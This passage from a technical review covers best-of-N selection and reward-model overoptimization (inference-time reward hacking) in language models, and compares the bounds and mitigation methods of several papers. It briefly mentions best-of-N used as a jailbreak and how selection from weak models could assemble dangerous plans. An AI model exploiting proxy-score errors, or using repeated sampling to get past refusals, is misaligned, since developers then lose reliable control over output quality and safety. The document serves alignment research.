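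Conversely, a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget. For example, 5.91 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 48%. Heavy-tailed scores allow even more extreme cases, as the theory section showed.

Best-of-64 also limits the KL divergence on each prompt to 3.17 nats, whereas a trained model that averages 3.17 nats across prompts could be unchanged on 99 prompts out of 100 and 317 nats away on the last.

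Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods. OpenAI makes the same point in saying that "not all nats are equal." Best-of-N gains more per nat when the amount of optimization is small, but reinforcement learning needs much less computation when it is large. The proxy score is a better basis for comparing methods that use the same proxy, but it can't be used to compare experiments with different reward models.

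### Whether training breaks correlations that sampling keeps

Alignment researchers have argued in online forums about whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than selection at the same proxy score. Those who think it is point out that selection keeps whatever correlations exist in the reference model's answers. If persuasive answers tend to be true, picking the most persuasive of 1,000 answers will usually return one that is truer than average. Reinforcement learning could instead strengthen whatever makes answers persuasive and leave their truthfulness unchanged.

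If persuasiveness (the proxy score) and truthfulness are jointly normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, choosing the most persuasive of 1,000 answers raises persuasiveness by 3.24 standard deviations and truthfulness by 2.27, on average. A change to the model that raises only persuasiveness, by the same 3.24 standard deviations, leaves truthfulness unchanged.

A KL penalty, however, discourages shifting persuasiveness alone. Doing so takes 10.3 nats in this example, because it produces many answers that the reference model would rarely write. Shifting both quantities in line with their correlation gives the same persuasiveness for only 5.2 nats, so ideal training with a penalty would keep the correlation. Real training may not find the ideal solution, and a model may be unable to represent it, so whether the correlation remains depends on what weight updates do in practice.

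Selection has a clear advantage over an exponential tilt when the proxy makes a rare but enormous error. Suppose there are a million equally likely sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one more, just as likely, with a mistaken score of 100,000. Best-of-100 returns the mistaken sentence about once in 10,000 times, as does choosing at random among sentences that score above 99. An exponential tilt can return it more than half the time while changing the relative probabilities of the ordinary sentences by less than 2%. Capping the scores at 100 would remove the problem.

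Sceptics answer that selection may seem safer only because people never apply much of it. Reinforcement learning often produces answers that the reference model would give with probability below e^−30. Matching 30 nats with best-of-N would take around 30 trillion draws, and nobody knows whether the selected answer would be safe. The gold-model experiments partly support the sceptics, since the two methods had similar gold scores at the same proxy score. However, the models in those experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

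### Whether selection from a weak model could be dangerous

The same bounds are relevant to a disagreement about reference models that are too weak to plan anything dangerous by themselves. People disagree about whether such a model could be dangerous in combination with a selection step, if its answers are selected by a much more capable system or with a badly flawed score.

The argument for safety is that the choice adds little information. Choosing one of 1,024 answers conveys only 10 bits, however clever the chooser is, and the rest of the answer comes from the weak model. If all the dangerous plans together have a probability of e^−100 under that model, choosing among a billion answers raises that probability to at most e^−79. Each further bit of selection requires about twice as many draws, so adding computing power increases selection very slowly.

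One objection is that real systems may select many times. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and picks each from ten candidates, the KL divergence can reach about 1,400 nats, and selection can make a given sequence of actions up to 10^1000 times more likely. These limits are too loose to usefully constrain the whole sequence, even though each selection is weak. A capable selector can do most of the planning and use the weak model only to suggest possible next steps.

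Budgets can also be very large. Brown and colleagues allowed 10,000 attempts per problem and found that a weak model can solve problems it almost never solves on a single attempt. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Marklund and colleagues, which presents a theoretical model of an agent optimizing an objective over a very large space of outcomes. In that model, the agent's performance is catastrophic with high probability. The result is only theoretical, but it shows that having many options can itself be dangerous when the objective is imperfect.

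The bound also helps little if harmful answers are not rare. When one answer in 100 is harmful and the score favours harmful answers, best-of-64 returns one 47% of the time. Some people select for harm on purpose. Beirami and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that use best-of-N as a jailbreak, a way to get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse.

The two sides can agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about how often a weak model produces the ingredients of something harmful. When selection is a single choice among whole answers, sampling can help settle this, but it takes many draws. If none of M independent draws is harmful, the true rate is below about 3/M with 95% confidence. At that confidence, showing that best-of-1,000 gives a harmful answer less than once in 1,000 times on a given prompt would take about three million draws, all harmless. If best-of-16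 were applied at each of ten steps, the same test on whole answers would take more than three thousand trillion draws.

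## Guarantees and methods for limiting overoptimization

Best-of-N selection can make an answer at most N times as probable as it was before selection. Researchers have used this limit to work out how much true quality a developer can count on, given how accurate the proxy score is on ordinary answers. Others have changed the selection step so that a large N does less harm.

### A bound from average error and coverage

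Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss from selecting with an imperfect proxy. The loss is the gap in average true quality between the selected answers and a target distribution, meaning some better distribution of answers that a developer would like to match. The bound depends on two quantities:

- ε is the typical size of the proxy's error. It is the square root of the average squared difference between proxy score and true quality, taken over the reference model's ordinary answers.
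- C measures coverage, or how well the reference model's samples include good answers. For each answer, divide its probability under the target distribution by its probability under the reference model, then average over answers from the target.

A small C means good coverage. If the target is a random pick from the best 5% of the reference model's answers, each of those answers is 20 times as probable under the target as under the reference model, so C is 20.

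Let scores and true quality lie between 0 and R. Once N exceeds a certain multiple of C × log(R/ε),

loss ≤ constant × [ R × C × log(R/ε) / N + ε√N ]

The part that shrinks with N reflects the risk that none of the N answers is as good as the target's, and the part that grows reflects the proxy's errors. The growing part follows from the factor-N bound, because selection can raise the average squared error from ε² to at most N × ε², so the average error is at most √N × ε.

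The two parts are about equal when

N ≈ ( R × C × log(R/ε) / ε )^(2/3)

For example, let R = 1, ε = 0.01 and C = 20, and set the constant to 1.

| N | Risk of missing good answers | Proxy errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 440 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Real reward models can be expected to have errors far larger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.3, the bound's error term exceeds 1 once N reaches 12. No loss can exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound then guarantees nothing.

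The bound is more useful for showing how the loss depends on the proxy's error. If that error shrinks to an eighth, the best N rises about fourfold and the guaranteed loss falls to about a quarter. Huang and colleagues prove that no method restricted to samples and their scores can guarantee a loss below a quarter of ε√C, a limit that would fall to an eighth with the same reduction in error. They also prove that best-of-N can't close the gap between these two rates in the worst case, for any N.

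A simple case shows how a loss of ε√N can arise. Suppose the model gives a bad answer with probability 1/N, and the proxy overrates that answer by ε√N but scores everything else correctly. The average squared error is then ε². If the overrating is just enough to rank the bad answer first, best-of-N returns it whenever it is sampled, which happens about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for each N some such combination of model and proxy exists. The worst combination changes with N, so the theorem doesn't mean that any particular reward model will keep getting worse as N grows.

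Tuned best-of-N does much better when coverage is good for every answer and not just on average. Let C∞ be the largest ratio between the target and reference probabilities. Then

loss ≤ constant × [ R × e^(−N/C∞) + ε√N ]

For the best-5% target, C∞ is also 20. With ε = 0.01, about 92 draws are enough, and the sum is 0.11 instead of 0.42. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this matches the best that any method could guarantee.

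The two measures of coverage can also differ widely. If 99.9% of the target's answers have a ratio of about 10 and the other 0.1% have a ratio of 10,000, C is about 20 but C∞ is 10,000. When answers are either right or wrong, the natural target is a random correct answer. Every correct answer then has the same ratio, so C and C∞ are equal and tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

### Limiting the effect of the score separately from N

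In best-of-N, a larger N finds better answers but also makes selection rely more heavily on the proxy score. Huang and colleagues separate these effects in a method they call InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each answer the weight

weight = max( 0, (score − t) / β )

where β is a setting and t is a cutoff that the program calculates. The steps are:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff t at which the average weight of the N answers is 1.
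3. Go through a batch of answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the program accepts none of them, return one more unselected draw.

The weight is roughly the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability, and it can't exceed about R/β for any N. A small β makes the method greedy, and a large β keeps it close to the reference model. This weighting maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1. Unlike the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence heavily penalizes very large increases in probability.

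With β set to about ε/√C, the loss is at most a constant times ε√C, which is the best possible rate. The method needs roughly R√C/ε draws, or about 450 in the example, which is somewhat more than tuned best-of-N needs. More draws never weaken the guarantee. Accuracy can still fall as N grows, but only if it started out better than the guarantee. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing ε and C, which developers usually don't know.

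The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, MATH, and the maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The next table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Best-of-N used N = 8,192, and pessimism used the same budget with the best β.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
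|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-8,192 did worse than a single answer. The setup also gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at a value that was probably too large. They suspect that the differences are small because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N does well in that case.

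### A more favourable verdict from win rates

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, though Adam Block is also an author of the earlier paper. It measures success by win rate against a new answer sampled from the reference model, with true quality deciding each comparison. It measures the proxy by its pairwise error, e, which is the share of random pairs of answers that the proxy and true quality rank differently. A tie in only one of the two rankings counts as half an error.

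Their measure of coverage starts from a cap M on how much selection may multiply any answer's probability. The left-out share at M is the part of the target distribution that doesn't fit under this cap. For the best-5% target, it is one half at M = 10 and zero from M = 20. The bound for best-of-N is

loss in win rate ≤ constant × [ N × e × log(1/e) + left-out share at M = N / log(1/e) ]

They also prove that any method based on samples and scores has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times the smallest value, over all M, of

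M × e + left-out share at M

Tuned best-of-N matches this limit apart from a logarithmic factor, so by this standard it is essentially optimal.

Too large an N still does harm, because N multiplies the pairwise error. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing N answers and returning one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. This is the quantilizer from the previous section, with q = 1/M. Its bound is

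loss in win rate ≤ constant × [ left-out share at M + M × e + 1/N ]

With M fixed, a larger N can only improve the guarantee. The program needs no cutoff calculation and no acceptance step, only the ranking.

The paper is purely theoretical, and its bounds are no easier to apply to real reward models than the earlier ones. With a pairwise error of 10%, N × e reaches 1 at N = 10, where the bound becomes uninformative because a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The reward models in OpenAI's summarization study disagreed with labelers on about 30% of pairs, although some of that reflected disagreement among the labelers themselves.

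Developers often measure win rates against a stronger model instead of the reference model. Sriraman and Block extend their results to this case if the stronger model assigns no answer more than L times the probability that the reference model assigns it. The error term in the bound then grows by a factor of L, which may be very large for long answers.

### Why the two theories disagree

The theories disagree because average quality depends on how much better one answer is than another, while win rate depends only on which is better. An answer at the 99th percentile of true quality beats a random answer 99% of the time, and one at the 99.99th percentile does so 99.99% of the time. Choosing the first instead of the second lowers the win rate by about one percentage point, even if the second is a hundred times as good. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N is suboptimal using cases with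 rare answers of this kind, which greatly affect average quality but barely change win rate.

The same mistake can also produce a large error on one measure and a small error on the other. If a reward model greatly overrates one answer in a thousand, the mistake adds at most about 0.2 percentage points to the pairwise error, however extreme the score, while the squared error grows with the square of the overrating. If most answers are almost equally good and the reward model makes tiny errors that scramble their order, the squared error is negligible but the pairwise error is large.

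Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error gives no general guarantee about average quality. They also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best β, loses arbitrarily many times as much win rate as their own method.

They argue that win rate is the more natural goal when people only compare answers, since nobody observes a numerical quality score. Win rate has a drawback when some answers are dangerous, because an answer slightly worse than its opponent and a disastrous one each count as one loss.

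In both theories, large N causes harm through rare answers that the proxy scores very inaccurately, and neither measure of average accuracy rules out such answers. Both remedies replace the growing factor N with a fixed cap.

### Combining several reward models

An older approach is to improve the score itself. In 2023, Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models so that an answer must do well with more than one. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, Eisenstein et al. found that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it. Training and running several reward models also takes a lot of compute.

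Shared errors are a likely reason for the incomplete success. Suppose the errors of any two reward models have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging four models then reduces the variance of the error to 62.5% of its value for one model, and adding more models can't reduce it below 50%. If all the models learned from similar comparisons and all overrate long answers, the average will overrate them too.

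### Choosing less greedily among the N answers

Soft best-of-N draws and scores N answers as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to

e^(λ × score)

When λ = 0, every answer in the batch is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Verdun and colleagues proposed this version in 2025, and Aminian and colleagues analysed a smoothed best-of-N the same year.

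The first section's example about salt in the sea shows how such methods hedge. Its four answers had proxy scores of 1.4, 0.3, 2.1 and −0.9 and true qualities of 8, 5, 6 and 1. The table gives the chance of returning each answer.

| Method | Quality 8 | Quality 5 | Quality 6 | Quality 1 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Soft best-of-4, λ = 1 | 29% | 10% | 58% | 3% | 6.3 |
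| Pessimism weights, β = 0.5 | 33% | 0% | 68% | 0% | 6.7 |
| Random pick from the top two | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 7.0 |

All three alternatives do better here because the proxy overrates the top answer. If the true qualities of the top two answers were swapped, best-of-4 would return an answer of quality 8, and the alternatives would average 6.9, 7.4 and 7.0. Hedging helps only when the top-ranked answer is often worse than those just below it.

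In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues add a method called Best-of-Poisson. A program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many answers and returns the highest-scoring. Averaging the best-of-N formula over the possible numbers of draws shows that this multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by

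(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1))

The factor is largest at the top of the ranking, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of draws. As earlier sections showed, both this method and ordinary best-of-N come close to the best possible trade-off between proxy rank and KL divergence. With an average of 16 draws, the winner's average percentile is 93.8, compared with 94.1 for best-of-16. The practical advantage of this method is that μ can take any positive value, so a developer can adjust the amount of selection more finely than with whole numbers of draws.

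Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself. In the paper's experiments, true quality rose and then fell as μ increased, just as it did with N. To choose the setting, the researchers developed an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true-quality scores, which might come from a stronger but slower judge. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile and then finds the setting at which a small further increase would change average true quality by zero. For best-of-N, this means solving

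∫ Q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

where Q is the quality-by-rank curve. The algorithm solves similar equations for μ and for λ.

### When a single best N exists

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average true quality has at most one turning point as N, or μ, increases, so the curve can have only the four shapes listed in the theory section. The theorem as printed is too broad because it covers any bounded, non-negative true quality.

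For a counterexample, rank a reference model's answers by proxy score and suppose they are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles, bad from there to the 99.9th, and good again above it. All answers below the 50th percentile are bad. The chance that best-of-N returns a good answer is then

0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N

This rises from 40% at N = 1 to 61% at N = 3, falls to 7% at N = 30, and rises again to 63% at N = 1,000.

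The four-way classification is safe when Q itself has at most one turning point, as the result by Gui and colleagues in the theory section implies. Otherwise HedgeTune may stop at a trough or at the lower of two peaks. For best-of-N, a developer with the same labelled answers can avoid this by calculating the whole curve with WebGPT's pool estimator.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods in two settings. In the artificial one, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt. The researchers set true quality equal to the proxy score, except in a top band of scores where quality fell as the score rose. Even when this band covered only 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with the best λ selected answers with about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N did once N reached about 50.

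The more realistic test used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, with 12,600 answers to each prompt. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, served as the gold reward model. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where overoptimization occurred, the researchers could find the N or μ at which true quality peaked, and soft best-of-N reached that peak without the later fall. In runs where selecting by the proxy always lowered true quality, the best λ was zero, which means no selection.

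*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes this approach for improving little on ordinary best-of-N. It argues that best-of-N already keeps the KL divergence small, so another limit of the same kind adds little.

### Adapting to the scores near the top

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose how greedy to be separately for each prompt. They rescale proxy scores so that the maximum possible score is 1 and look at how answers bunch near it. They assume that the share of answers within a distance x of the maximum is about

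x^(1/κ)

With κ = 2, one in 10 answers scores within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 0.5 only one in 10,000 does. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, whereas in the theory section a heavy tail meant that enormous errors were fairly common.

The method works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and rank them by proxy score.
2. Estimate κ from the top √N or so. Take the distance from the maximum of the first answer below this group, divide it by the distance of each answer in the group, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Statisticians call this the Hill estimator.
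3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ over many prompts.
4. Pick an answer at random, with weights proportional to (1 + (α − 1) × score/T)^(1/(α − 1)), where T is a setting.

As α approaches 1, the weights become those of soft best-of-N with λ = 1/T. When α is 2, they increase linearly with the score. With T = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.99 is 134 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5 in the limit α = 1. The factor is 17 at α = 1.1, 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2. Since κ₀ is the median, about half of all prompts have an α above 1.5, where selection favors high scores only mildly.

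The justification is a bound on the loss, similar to that of Huang and colleagues. It favours greedy selection when high scores are rare and cautious selection when they are common. The bound takes the average size of the proxy's error as given and doesn't establish that prompts with many high scores have a greater number of misleading ones. A reward model that gave a few bad answers scores far above all the others would tend to have a small κ, so the method would select greedily when heavy-tailed error does most harm. The estimate of κ also depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring every answer's distance from the maximum leaves the ranking unchanged but doubles κ.

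Hsu and colleagues tested N up to 1,024 on GSM8K, MATH and the same parts of MMLU, using three reference models with about 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters and the four reward models in the table above. They report that accuracy tended to rise and then fall under ordinary and soft best-of-N, but levelled off early under the pessimistic method. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic method, and its accuracy didn't fall. They found the same pattern on AlpacaFarm with AlpacaRM as the gold reward model. They plot these results as curves and don't give the size of the gains in the main text.

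The comparison may be unfair to the pessimistic method. Hsu and colleagues write its weights as proportional to the score, without the cutoff that lets Huang and colleagues' version ignore low-scoring answers, which makes it more conservative than the original. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate of κ is noisy when N is below 50 and can mislead when scores form several clusters.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

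The methods described so far use only the proxy scores. *From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block, also measures how unusual each answer is. It reverses a reinforcement learning technique in which a program seeks out situations that a small network predicts badly because the network hasn't seen them before. Yu and colleagues treat a bad prediction as a warning, since the reward model may be unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

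A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers inside the network before it produces a score. The researchers train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers from the same prompt and answer. The training data are ordinary answers from the reference model, so nobody has to label them. The predictor should then do well on familiar kinds of answers and badly on others. At selection time, each answer receives

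cautious score = proxy score − λ × (squared prediction error)

and the program returns the answer with the highest cautious score. Calculating the penalty costs about as much as calculating the proxy score.

In the tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers and the OASST reward model scored them, with N up to 512. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions, so MATH-500 tested it on harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, tested it on a different field.

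| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. Accuracy with caution fell 1.5 points from its peak in the paper's own results, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with N. The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement, which is the relative difference between caution's peak accuracy and the proxy's accuracy at N = 512.

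On the other two sets, the penalty alone beat the combination, so adding the proxy score made selection worse. A developer in that situation would do better to drop the reward model, but would need labelled answers to find that out.

The gains may come partly from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and the predictor learned from answers to such prompts. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. In another, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. If the checker can't parse answers in the wrong format, a penalty that removes them will raise measured accuracy even if the penalty barely tracks the quality of the reasoning.

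In further tests on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's internal numbers with those of a randomly initialized network. No penalty setting then gave more than 74.9% accuracy at N = 512, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of the original design. They also tried full-sized predictors, which had about half the prediction error of most of the lightweight ones but ended with lower accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, against 81.3% to 82.2%). The researchers suggest that a very good predictor also reproduces unfamiliar answers well and so fails to flag them.

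The paper includes a proof that caution outperforms best-of-N in a simplified model where answers follow a bell curve in many dimensions and both quality and proxy score are linear. In this model, score and quality jointly follow a bell curve, so quality under best-of-N can't rise and then fall. The proof therefore shows that caution can recover quality lost to noise, but it doesn't cover the rise and fall in quality seen in the experiments.

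### What each method needs

| Method | Extra models | Main setting | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | None | β, which depends on proxy error and coverage | Scores on the same bounded scale as quality |
| Random pick from the top 1/M | None | M, which depends on pairwise error and coverage | Only a ranking |
| Soft best-of-N with HedgeTune | None | λ | Answers with true-quality scores |
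| Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune | None | μ | Answers with true-quality scores, and a single peak |
| Best-of-Tails | None | T and κ₀ | A known maximum score, the assumed shape near it, and preferably 50 or more draws |
| Caution | A small predictor | λ | Unlabelled ordinary answers, and access to the reward model's internal numbers |
| Ensembles | Several reward models | How to combine the scores | Errors that differ between models |

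HedgeTune requires labelled answers, and the other methods have settings that are hard to choose well without such answers. On GSM8K, caution worked best when the penalty made up about 80% of the combined score, while on BigBench-Hard it worked best with the penalty alone. A developer who has labelled answers can also use them to cap N, as in the experiments on checkable answers, so a more complicated method is worth using only if it does better than the cap.

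Methods that only reweight answers by proxy score can't achieve an average quality above the highest point of the quality-by-rank curve, because over many batches they return a mixture of answers from different ranks. Caution and ensembles change the ranking, which can raise that limit. On GSM8K, accuracy with caution at N = 512 was 1.8 points above the best accuracy of ordinary best-of-N at any N tested.
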